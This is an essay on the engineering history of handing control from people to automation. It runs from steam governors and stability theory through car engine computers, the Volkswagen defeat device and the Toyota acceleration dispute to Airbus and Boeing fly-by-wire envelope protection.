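# What engineering history shows about handing control from people to automation

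## Control loops and the ways people and machines share them

Automatic control uses a device instead of a person to keep a quantity such as speed, temperature or altitude close to a desired value. Greek engineers of the third century BC used float valves to regulate water clocks, and in the early 17th century Cornelius Drebbel built a furnace whose thermometer worked a valve in the flue, as Bissell recounts in *A History of Automatic Control*. From the steam engine onward, engineers applied automatic control to jobs that people had done by hand, and over two centuries it spread to cars, aircraft and electricity grids. Stock exchanges adopted automatic rules for pausing trading. A handover is the transfer of a control or oversight task from a person to a machine. In most handovers people kept part of the work, and a few terms are needed to describe which part.

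### A steam engine with a person at the valve

Suppose a steam engine drives a mill, and the miller wants the shaft to turn 60 times a minute. An attendant stands at the steam valve. When someone disconnects a pair of millstones, the load drops and the engine speeds up. The attendant sees this on a gauge, closes the valve a little, waits, and checks the gauge again.

That is a control loop, a repeated cycle in which someone or something measures a quantity, compares it with a target and corrects it. The gauge is the sensor, and 60 turns a minute is the target. The valve is the actuator, the part that physically changes the process. The attendant is the controller, who moves the valve according to the gap between the measured and desired speed. Feedback is the return path by which the effect of each correction appears in the next measurement. This lets the attendant hold the speed without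 knowing how much load came off or how good the coal is.

How well the loop works also depends on its gain and delay. Gain is the size of the correction for a given error, so an attendant who gives the valve a half turn for each extra revolution has twice the gain of one who gives it a quarter turn. Delay is the time between a change in speed and the correction taking effect. It includes noticing the change, deciding what to do, moving the hand, and waiting for steam already past the valve to do its work.

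The centrifugal governor adjusts an engine's steam valve in place of an attendant. It has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins around a vertical spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the valve. When it slows, they drop and the valve opens. The weights and lengths of the parts set the target speed, and the leverage of the linkage sets the gain. James Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a similar pendulum regulating millstones at the Albion Mill in London, and by the end of the 1780s the firm was fitting governors to its engines. Thomas Mead already held a patent on essentially the same device. Boulton and Watt tried to keep theirs secret, Bissell writes, but a copy appeared in 1793 and governors spread through England over the next ten years.

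### Why engines hunted, and what Maxwell added

Wider use exposed three faults. First, a lighter load left the engine running permanently faster, because the valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay partly raised, and they stay raised only while the engine runs a little fast. Power engineers call this offset droop, and later made use of it. Second, the governor responded slowly to changes in load. Third, engines hunted, meaning that their speed swung above and below the target without settling.

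Hunting happens because the governor's corrections lag behind the engine's speed. When the engine runs too fast, the governor closes the valve. The machinery and the balls have inertia, so the valve is still too far closed when the speed returns to the target, and the speed keeps falling. The governor then opens the valve too far. If each swing is smaller than the last, the engine settles. A higher gain makes each correction larger, and past some point the swings stop shrinking. Friction in the linkage, which Bissell names as a cause of hunting, also contributes because the parts stick until enough force has built up and then move with a jerk.

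In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of governors mathematically. His interest came from electrical measurement. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, Jenkin's governor controlled the spinning of a coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. Maxwell distinguished "moderators", which reduce a change in speed but don't fully correct it, from true governors, which keep increasing the resistance to motion while the machine runs too fast, until it returns to exactly its normal speed. He then showed that a small disturbance in a machine with a true governor can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less. The machine is stable only if every disturbance dies away, with or without swinging.

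For Jenkin's governor, in which a spinning piece drags a loose wheel around and the wheel works a brake, the condition for stability comes to this (slightly rearranged):

Y × (F/M + Y/B) > G

Here M and B are the moments of inertia of the machine and of the governor's moving wheel. F measures how hard an error in speed pushes the wheel, G how strongly the wheel's position brakes the machine, and Y the viscous drag on the wheel. G, the governing power, stands alone on the right, so an engineer who keeps raising it will eventually break the inequality. Jenkin did this in practice when he made the regulation more and more rapid, until the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. By the same formula, more drag can restore stability. With no drag, the left side is zero, and a governor of this design cannot be stable at any setting. Maxwell recommended hanging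 the governor's weight in a thick liquid. The liquid resists movement but has no effect once the parts come to rest, unlike sticking friction, which makes an engine hunt.

Before Maxwell's condition, an engine builder found out whether a governor would hunt by running it. The condition used constants that the builder could measure on the machine, and Maxwell explained how to measure F and G. He could not solve the general problem for more complicated machines. Edward Routh solved it in a prize essay of 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz later solved it independently for a colleague studying water turbines. Engineers took little notice of this work for a long time. Bissell writes that few engineers were concerned with the dynamics of feedback at the end of the century, although by then they had produced governors that worked well in a range of applications.

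### What delay does to a human controller

A steam engine is fairly forgiving. If the attendant looks away, the speed drifts to a new level and in most conditions stays there. Other processes run away, because a deviation feeds its own growth. A stick balanced on a fingertip is the familiar case: the further it leans, the faster it falls. The simplest description of such a process is

dx/dt = ax

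where x is the deviation from the target and a, a positive number, is its growth rate. Left alone, the deviation doubles every 0.69/a seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

Now add a controller that pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with gain k, but acts on what it measured d seconds ago:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

The gain has to exceed a, or the correction is weaker than the growth. It also cannot be too large, or the loop hunts as Jenkin's governor did. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that the range between the two closes entirely when ad reaches 1. The reason is visible at the edge of stability, where the deviation swings steadily, neither growing nor shrinking. If it swings at frequency ω, the equation requires a = k·cos(ωd) and ω = k·sin(ωd). Dividing one by the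 other and writing θ for ωd gives

ad = θ / tan θ

For any angle θ between zero and a right angle, θ is smaller than tan θ, so ad is always below 1. Raising the gain raises θ and shortens the longest delay the loop can tolerate. The controller that tolerates the most delay is therefore the one with the lowest gain that still works, barely above a, and even that one fails once the delay reaches 1/a.

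The deviation must grow by a factor of less than about 2.7 in the time d that a correction takes to arrive, which means it must take longer than 0.69 × d to double.

*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) reports reaction times for 27 people. On average, they took 227 milliseconds to press a button when a light flashed, 258 when they had to choose between two buttons, and 270 to correct a simulated stick that had briefly vanished from the screen. With a delay d of 0.27 seconds, the shortest doubling time that proportional feedback can handle is 0.69 × 0.27, or about 0.19 seconds. If a process doubles every 0.5 seconds, its growth rate a is 1.39 per second, ad is 0.37, and any gain from 1.39 up to about 5 will stabilise it. If it doubles every 0.2 seconds, ad is 0.94 and the usable gains run only from 3.47 to about 3.8, so the person has to get the strength of the response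 right to within about ten per cent. If it doubles every 0.15 seconds, ad is 1.25 and no gain works. An electronic controller with a delay of 10 milliseconds could in principle stabilise a process that doubles every 7 milliseconds.

Experiments on people broadly support this. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, had operators stabilise a first-order process, the same kind as in the equation above, while it became more and more unstable. When they lost control depended mainly on their effective time delay. Kovacs and colleagues lengthened the delay in steps of 50 milliseconds and looked for the shortest simulated stick each person could balance (shorter sticks fall faster). In theory, the minimum length grows with the square of the delay, and for most participants it roughly did. But all 27 needed a longer stick than the theoretical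 minimum. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in sensing the stick and applying the force, which is what one would expect if people cannot hold their gain within a very narrow range.

The 1/a limit applies to proportional feedback, and more sophisticated controllers can tolerate longer delays. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report that for a process with a single unstable growth rate, the best fixed linear controller can tolerate delays of up to 2/a, which would cut the minimum doubling time for our slow human to about 0.09 seconds. Kunisch and Rodrigues address the delay with prediction, in which the controller estimates where the process will be when the correction takes effect and responds to that estimate. People seem to do something similar. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* models a person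 balancing a stick as a delayed controller with a prediction term based on the forces already applied. But prediction needs a good model of the process, and in a runaway process the prediction errors grow too. The 0.19-second doubling time is therefore a rough guide to where human control becomes unreliable.

### Four tasks that engineers can automate separately

The attendant at the valve did four jobs: steering, which meant moving the actuator from moment to moment; setting the target, if the miller left that to the attendant; watching for anything going wrong; and deciding when to stop the engine. Watt's governor took over only the steering.

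In aviation, control and monitoring can be automated separately, as Wiener and Curry (1980) point out in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report. A pilot can fly by hand while computers check for errors, or monitor the flight while an autopilot flies. Wiener and Curry also describe control of an aircraft as a set of nested loops, in which the outer loops set targets for the inner ones. The innermost is the yaw damper, which suppresses an oscillation that is usually too quick for a person to correct. Outside it is directional control, by hand or by autopilot, then navigation, then flight planning, which requires only occasional decisions. Engineers automated the fast inner loops first, as human reaction delays would suggest, and Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep making the outermost decisions.

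Deciding whether to stop is a separate function from monitoring. Wiener and Curry describe an accident in which a Texas International DC-9 was taking off from Denver at about 150 knots when it gave a false stall warning. The airspeed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before, but they had only an instant to choose. They abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. In another accident, a captain continued a landing despite three correct alerts from the ground proximity warning system and crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast. In both cases, machines did some of the monitoring and people decided whether to stop. The warning systems had no authority, which here means how far a controller may move the thing it controls and whether anyone can override it. Wiener and Curry remark that if engineers had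 automated the decision at Denver, it would have rested with "some distant software designer".

Supervisory control is the usual name for an arrangement in which one controller sets targets or watches while another does the moment-to-moment work. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied remotely operated machines, did much to establish the term. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a robot arm whose operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task while the computer carried out the well-defined ones. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a weakness of arrangements in which the human supervisor's main duty is takeover, or resuming control after a fault or alarm. They rely on skills that the person no longer practises.

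Usage varies, but a person "in the loop" normally has to act or approve before the process continues, while a person "on the loop" can intervene but does not have to. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find both phrases too vague to be much use. They distinguish a loop that carries information to a person from one that also carries instructions back, and argue that talk of "the loop" blurs the two. The objection seems right, because a supervisor who sees everything but has half a second to respond has very little control.

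*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a finer scale. Its levels of automation run from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer decides and acts and may not tell the person. At the lower levels, the computer offers options or recommends one. The most important step for oversight is from level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects in time. If the person is distracted, the computer does nothing at level 5 but carries out its choice at level 6. The scale is useful, but it combines several tasks into one number, and an aircraft can rank high for steering and low for stopping.

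Trading halts, the automatic pauses that exchanges impose when prices move too far, automate the decision to stop a process that was already largely automated. In engines, aircraft and power grids, by contrast, machines took over adjustments that people had been making. A halt rule stops trading for a set time once a price movement crosses a threshold. It has no target price and makes no running corrections. Its gain and delay matter less than where the exchange sets the threshold. If the threshold is too low, the halt interrupts markets that would have recovered by themselves, and if it is too high, the halt comes after the damage.

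## How emissions law put computers in charge of car engines

The driver of a Model T Ford used a lever on the steering wheel to set the ignition timing, the moment in each cycle when the spark fires. Cook, Grizzle and Sun, in *Engine Control*, note that a driver who forgot to retard the spark before cranking the engine could break an arm, and that one who failed to advance it on the road lost power and wasted fuel. Many later cars had a choke, a flap that restricts the air entering a cold engine to make the fuel mixture richer. The driver pulled out a knob to close the choke before starting and pushed it back in as the engine warmed.

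Simple mechanisms took over much of the control of spark and fuel long before computers did. Spinning weights and vacuum capsules in the distributor adjusted the spark timing as engine speed and load changed. The carburettor metered petrol using the suction of air rushing through a narrowed passage. But none of these devices measured the exhaust. A mechanic adjusted the mixture and timing in the workshop, and the settings drifted until the next service.

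Drivers could tolerate that drift. The pressure for something better came from laws on exhaust gas, which drivers can't judge from their seats.

### Why the 1970 limits called for a computer

The first US limits on exhaust applied to 1968 cars, and carmakers met them mostly with leaner mixtures and altered spark timing. These changes hurt fuel economy and made cars less pleasant to drive, which encouraged owners to tamper with them, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90 per cent cuts in carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides (NOx) by the mid-1970s. Nobody knew how to achieve these cuts, and Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief sponsor in the Senate, accepted that "industries will be asked to do what seems to be impossible".

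The three pollutants were hard to control together because they respond differently to the mixture of air and fuel. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons come from fuel that has not burned completely, so a rich mixture produces the most. NOx forms when combustion is hot, and *Automotive Emissions Control* (Buckland and Cook, 2005) puts its peak at a slightly lean mixture of about 16 parts air to one part fuel by weight. The catalytic converters of 1975 treated only carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A three-way catalyst removes all three pollutants, but it has to add oxygen to some molecules and remove it from others, and it can do both only if the exhaust has almost no surplus oxygen or fuel.

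For petrol, that balance is at a ratio of about 14.7 to 1. If the mixture is leaner, the catalyst stops removing most of the NOx, and if it is richer, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons get through. Cook and colleagues plot the efficiency curves only from 14.2 to 14.8. An ordinary carburettor could not keep the mixture in such a narrow band as the weather, the load and its own parts changed.

American carmakers were sceptical of the three-way system. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president called it "a theoretical possibility" (Dexter, 1979, *Case Study of the Innovation Process*). In June 1976 California published tests of a Volvo that combined a three-way catalyst with an oxygen sensor and electronically controlled fuel injection. The car emitted 0.17 grams of NOx per mile, while the strictest standard Congress had set allowed 0.40, and it also met the limits for the other two pollutants.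 It used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models.

Congress had repeatedly delayed the original deadlines, but a much tighter NOx limit took effect for 1981 cars. According to the National Research Council, cars with three-way catalysts or fuel injection rose from 4.6 per cent of new US sales in 1980 to 69 per cent in 1981. A jump that large is hard to explain without the law. But the law was probably not sufficient by itself, since Dexter also credits cheaper components and competition from Volvo and Saab, which were trying to protect their American sales.

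### How the oxygen-sensor loop works

The driver presses the accelerator, which opens the throttle and lets in air. A meter in the intake measures the flow, and the computer uses it to calculate how much air each cylinder is getting. It divides that mass by 14.7 to get the mass of petrol needed. A cylinder that takes in half a gram of air needs 34 milligrams of petrol, so the computer opens the injector for as long as it should take to deliver that much. This first step is feedforward, meaning that the computer sets the amount of fuel before checking the result.

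An oxygen sensor in the exhaust, upstream of the catalyst, checks the mixture. It is a ceramic thimble with exhaust gas on one side and outside air on the other, and its voltage depends on the difference in oxygen between them. The voltage changes so sharply around the balanced air-fuel ratio that the sensor is in effect a switch. It indicates whether the mixture is rich or lean, but not by how much.

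Suppose ageing injectors deliver 3 per cent too little fuel. The air-fuel ratio rises to about 15.2 and the sensor reads lean. The computer gradually lengthens the injection pulses until the sensor reads rich, then starts shortening them.

Like Maxwell's "true governors", this loop leaves no permanent offset. The mixture still swings around its target because exhaust takes time to reach the sensor. Engineers tolerate this because the swings are small and the catalyst evens them out by storing a little oxygen.

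At 3,000 revolutions per minute, each cylinder needs a dose of fuel 25 times a second, so no driver could measure out the fuel by hand, even with a gauge showing the oxygen level. The driver still decides how much power to request. In the design that Cook and colleagues describe, the driver's changes to the air flow are a disturbance that the controller has to cancel out.

The computer sometimes controls the fuel without feedback from the sensor. The sensor works only when hot, so after a cold start the computer relies on the feedforward calculation and adds fuel, as the choke once did. Feedback is also too slow during sudden acceleration, because the engine's operating conditions have changed by the time the exhaust reaches the sensor. Under heavy load, the computer deliberately runs the engine on a fuel-rich mixture to prevent knock (premature detonation) and keep the catalyst from overheating.

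If the oxygen sensor fails, the computer falls back on the same open-loop calculation and usually turns on a warning light. The car remains drivable but pollutes more, and without the light the driver might never notice. California therefore required carmakers to install on-board diagnostics, software that monitors the emission controls. Later systems use a second oxygen sensor to check the catalyst. These diagnostics can detect a broken part, but the carmaker also writes the software that controls the working parts, and regulators relied mainly on tests to check how those parts behaved.

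### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emissions limits on a standard test, in which a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) also tested cars already in use, and required manufacturers to do the same at several mileages. These later tests guarded against parts that wore out, but much less against software that could recognise the test, because an owner's car on the same rollers would pass just as a new one did.

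Volkswagen's cars were diesels, which run lean, so a three-way catalyst cannot control their NOx emissions. Some had a trap that stores NOx and needs regular bursts of fuel-rich exhaust to clear it. Others injected a urea solution, which reacts with NOx over a catalyst. The engine computer controlled whichever system the car had. The trap used extra fuel and the other system used urea solution, both of which the owner had to pay for.

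The software had two calibrations, or sets of control values. Volkswagen admitted that one was meant to run only during certification testing, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA's notice of violation listed the signals that the software used to recognise a test: steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car being tested on rollers follows a published speed schedule while its steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on the road. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to the road calibration, which made them less effective. Under US law, anything that bypasses or disables a required emission control is a defeat device.

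The discovery came from a project meant to show European legislators that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, saw the diesels sold under the stricter American limits as proof, and it hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over five California routes covering highways, cities and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third generally met the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. West Virginia University later confirmed that the two worst cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU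 study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

The same two cars had passed the certification cycle in CARB's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made them easier to pass than the certification cycle, which includes a cold start. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and cautioned that three cars could not support general conclusions. One of the Volkswagens met the limit on parts of a long highway trip, while cruising steadily on flat ground. The gap between road and laboratory results was strong grounds for suspicion, but it could not by itself show whether the cause was a deliberate switch or controls that coped badly with hills and traffic.

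Regulators needed another sixteen months to get an explanation. The researchers submitted their report in May 2014, and a voluntary recall followed in December. Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The EPA's first notice, two weeks later, covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines (Automotive Fleet, *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs*, 2015). The 3.0-litre models that the agency added later brought the US total to about 590,000.

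According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the limit and the larger ones up to nine times. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

The control loops had not broken. The controller behaved differently when it detected an inspection, so a good result in the laboratory was no evidence about emissions on the road. Repeating the same test on more cars would not have revealed this, but measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test did.

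Regulators changed their methods in response. A week after its first notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. Europe began phasing in on-road tests with portable equipment in 2017. The ICCT later reviewed results for European diesels built before those tests. It found "suspicious" NOx levels, which it treats as a sign of a likely defeat device, in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a reading above it does not prove intent. Still, the figures suggest that the problem went well beyond one company.

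### Toyota and the fault that nobody could reproduce

Early engine computers controlled fuel and spark, while a cable still ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Toyota removed that linkage from the Camry in the 2002 model year. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer moved the throttle with a motor. This gave the computer far more authority, so a fault could in principle open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal.

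Complaints of unintended acceleration, meaning any acceleration the driver did not purposely cause, grew into a national controversy. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. In March 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to investigate whether the electronics were also a cause.

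NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and took apart components from vehicles whose owners had complained. They found several layers of protection, including a "limp home" mode that restricts the throttle and a fuel cut that limits engine speed when the pedal is released. They also found that two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors, or a software malfunction that the monitoring system did not detect, might cause a large throttle opening without leaving a fault code. They found no evidence that either had happened on the road.

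NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concludes that the electronics probably did not cause the large throttle openings that owners described. But it warns that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caution. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reported his announcement that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

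NHTSA had some evidence for another explanation, that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Its inspectors examined vehicles from incidents in 2010. Except in one case involving a trapped pedal, the event data recorders indicated that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so. In its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the agency judged that pressing the wrong pedal was the most likely cause of incidents in which drivers said the brakes had failed or the car had surged as they braked. It did not think this explained the rarer, prolonged incidents at high speed, which it attributed mostly to floor mats.

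The argument resumed in an Oklahoma court in October 2013. Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it crashed into an embankment, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had led a team that studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr argues that NASA had worked from incorrect information. NASA had been told that the main processor's memory had error correction, but it did not. NASA also never received the code for the separate monitoring chip.

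Barr's main claim was that one flipped bit could leave the throttle open and disable the fail-safes. One of the 24 programs, or tasks, on the main processor, called "Task X," calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described. The operating system used one unprotected bit per task to record whether it should run, so a stray error that flipped Task X's bit would stop the task. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. When the plaintiffs' team stopped the task in a test car, the throttle stuck and the car kept accelerating for about 30 seconds.

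The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could add punitive damages. Toyota continued to deny any defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) later called Barr's theory of the crash "not credible", citing a check run by the monitoring chip. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip would force the throttle to idle about a fifth of a second later. Barr accepted that the check existed but said that if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task died, the check did nothing until the foot came completely off. A frightened driver might pump the brake without ever fully releasing it. The explanation of the crash therefore depends on where Bookout's foot was when the task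 died, and no instrument recorded that moment. Neither critic was neutral. Barr was the plaintiffs' expert, and the article's author, who had not seen the source code, had since taken work from carmakers.

More testing was unlikely to resolve this. The 24 tasks can fail in more than 16 million combinations, each with many possible driving conditions. NASA also put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 1.4 billion miles, whereas Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system testing. At that rate, that much testing would have about a one in forty chance of encountering a single event, whatever its cause. Restarting the car also cleared the evidence of a software failure, so an inspection after a crash could find nothing wrong even if the software had failed.

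The two sides had also tested different things. Barr's team showed what could happen if a task stopped running, but not how often this happened on the road. NASA looked for a fault that would arise by itself and did not find one. There is good evidence that the design had a dangerous single point of failure, but much weaker evidence that this caused the Bookout crash. Given what the recorders showed, the evidence that it explains the complaints as a whole is weaker still.

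A brake override closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes. NASA noted that this protects against unwanted engine power whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or in the software. NHTSA said in 2011 that it would consider requiring brake overrides, along with event data recorders. According to Barr, Toyota could have added a similar safeguard to the Camry's monitoring chip at no extra cost per car, because the chip already had the necessary signals.

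## How fly-by-wire came between pilots and control surfaces

Aircraft engineers began replacing mechanical linkages with electronics about thirty years before Toyota did. An aircraft steers with hinged surfaces. Elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and a rudder on the fin swings the nose left or right. For decades pilots moved these surfaces through cables and rods, later with hydraulic assistance. Fly-by-wire replaces that linkage with electrical signals and puts a computer between the stick and the surfaces. The computer can then add its own corrections or limit the pilot's commands.

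### What happens between the stick and the tail

When the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls back on the side-stick, a small lever beside the seat, sensors convert its position into an electrical signal. The signal goes to the elevator and aileron computer, or ELAC, which commands the elevators, as Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) explains. The computer also reads gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure how the aircraft is turning and accelerating, and probes that measure the air flowing past. One of the most important of these air measurements is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

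A set of equations called a control law turns these readings into a position for each surface. Hydraulic actuators then move the surfaces, and sensors on the actuators confirm that the surfaces have reached those positions.

In normal flight, the stick sets a target load factor rather than the angle of the elevators. Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in level flight. If the pilot asks for 1.3 g and the accelerometers measure 1.2, the computer raises the elevators a little further. If the pilot lets go, the target returns to 1 g and the computer holds the flight path, correcting for gusts by itself. The pilot is still flying by hand in the ordinary sense, but as a supervisor who sets targets while the computer moves the elevators to meet them.

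A wrong sensor reading can now move the elevators without the pilot touching anything, so designers install several sensors and have computers compare their readings. If three sensors read 2.1, 2.3 and 50 degrees, a computer that takes the middle value uses 2.3, and the faulty reading does no harm. If one sensor stays far from the other two for longer than a set time, the computer can ignore it for the rest of the flight.

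*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a system in which three computer channels perform the same calculation and a voter chooses the output, so two healthy channels overrule a corrupted one. Daniels, who helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, also kept three copies of every critical value in memory so the software could detect a flipped bit and restore the right value.

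Voting works only while the healthy inputs outnumber the faulty ones. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong, and with one sensor it has no second reading to compare.

### From yaw dampers to the A320

Electronics at first played a minor role in flight controls. The swept-wing jets of the late 1940s tended to swing and roll from side to side, so Boeing gave its B-47 bomber a yaw damper. A gyroscope sensed the swing, and an actuator moved the rudder to counter it. Automatic correction of this kind, added to the pilot's own control inputs, is called stability augmentation. Designers usually let these devices move a control surface only a few degrees. If one failed and pushed its actuator to its limit, the pilot could overcome it with the rest of the surface's travel.

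Fly-by-wire gave the electronics full authority. NASA first used it in the Lunar Landing Research Vehicle, a jet-powered machine for practising Moon landings. Shortly after the 1969 Moon landing, the agency approved a plan to try a digital version in an aeroplane. According to NASA, engineers replaced the entire mechanical control system of an F-8 Crusader, a Navy fighter, with wires and a spare Apollo guidance computer that had 38K of memory, 36K of it read-only. Gary Krier first flew the modified aircraft on 25 May 1972.

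The pilots had an analogue electronic backup but never needed it. The project later moved to three digital computers. In *Computers Take Flight*, Tomayko writes that one of the project's main contributions was evidence that such a system could keep working just as well after real faults. Airlines would need that evidence more than proof that a computer could fly an aircraft.

The F-16 fighter had four channels of analogue electronics and no mechanical backup. Its first flight, in 1974, was unplanned. During a fast taxi test, the prototype began to rock from side to side as the pilot, Phil Oestricher, tried to level it with a roll control that was far too sensitive. The aircraft scraped the runway, and Oestricher took off because staying on the ground looked more dangerous. The gain was too high, as it had been on Jenkin's governor, and engineers reduced it.

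Concorde had carried passengers with analogue fly-by-wire and a mechanical backup, but the A320, which entered service in 1988, brought digital fly-by-wire to the mass market. The original A320 kept mechanical connections only to the rudder and the tailplane, the small horizontal wing that carries the elevators. These let the crew keep the aircraft roughly level while they try to restore the computers.

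### Why designers wanted a computer there

The F-16's designers wanted an unstable aircraft. An ordinary aircraft is stable in pitch because its centre of gravity lies ahead of the point where changes in lift act, so a gust that raises the nose also creates a force that lowers it again. However, the tail usually has to push down to keep the aircraft balanced, and the wing has to carry that load as well as the aircraft's weight. Moving the centre of gravity back reduces the load and the resulting drag, and lets the aircraft turn more sharply. If the centre of gravity is far enough back, the nose keeps rising faster and faster after a gust lifts it.

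The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984, was an extreme case. The control engineer Gunter Stein put the growth rate of its instability at about 6 per second in the worst flight condition, so a disturbance doubled in about 0.12 seconds. With a human delay of 0.27 seconds, the disturbance would grow fivefold before the correction arrived. The growth rate times the delay is 1.6, well above the limit of 1 for proportional feedback. Even the best linear controller could tolerate a delay of only 0.33 seconds, so a pilot who predicted perfectly might just manage, with almost no room for error. The X-29's computers could adjust the surfaces 40 times a second. Even if the whole loop took 50 milliseconds, the growth rate times the delay would be only 0.3.

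NASA's *F-8 DFBW in flight* lists the X-29, F-117A and X-31 as aircraft that people could not fly if the computers failed or received incorrect data. Because the pilot cannot take over in those cases, safety depends entirely on backup electronics.

Airliners such as the A320 are stable enough for a pilot to fly by hand with the computers merely passing on the stick's movements, so Airbus adopted fly-by-wire for other reasons. One was weight, since wires and computers are lighter than long runs of cable and their pulleys, and a lighter aircraft burns less fuel. Another was that software could make different models handle alike, which shortened training for pilots who moved between them.

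Airbus also wanted to prevent pilots from losing control, so it used envelope protection, flight software that stops a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft beyond set limits. This is a bigger change than stabilising an aircraft faster than a person can, because the software limits decisions that pilots are quick enough to make.

### Whether pilots should be able to push through the limits

With its landing flaps retracted, an A320 in normal operation will not exceed 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. It will not bank beyond 67 degrees or raise its nose beyond 30 degrees. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers keep the wing close to its maximum lift without letting it stall.

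Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, is also fly-by-wire, but its pilots can override the limits set by its computers. If the aircraft banks more than about 35 degrees, the computers turn the control wheel back towards level, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. Near a stall, the control column becomes heavy to pull, but the pilot can overcome the force. A switch in the cockpit disconnects the main flight computers.

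Airbus argues that protection helps a frightened pilot who has only a few seconds to act. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead needs the steepest climb available. In an aircraft without protection, pulling too gently wastes performance, pulling too hard stalls the wing, and the best point between them is difficult to find. In an A320, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the protection prevents a stall. Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a captain may sometimes do better to overstress the aircraft than to hit the ground.

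Defenders of Boeing's view often cite a China Airlines 747 that rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. At the same speed, a 2.5 g limit would have made the curve at the bottom of the dive about 2.7 times wider, because the upward curve depends on the load factor minus one (4 against 1.5). The point is fair, but the example is weaker than it looks because the dive began when the aircraft rolled further and further while the crew dealt with an engine problem, and Airbus's bank limit would probably have stopped the roll.

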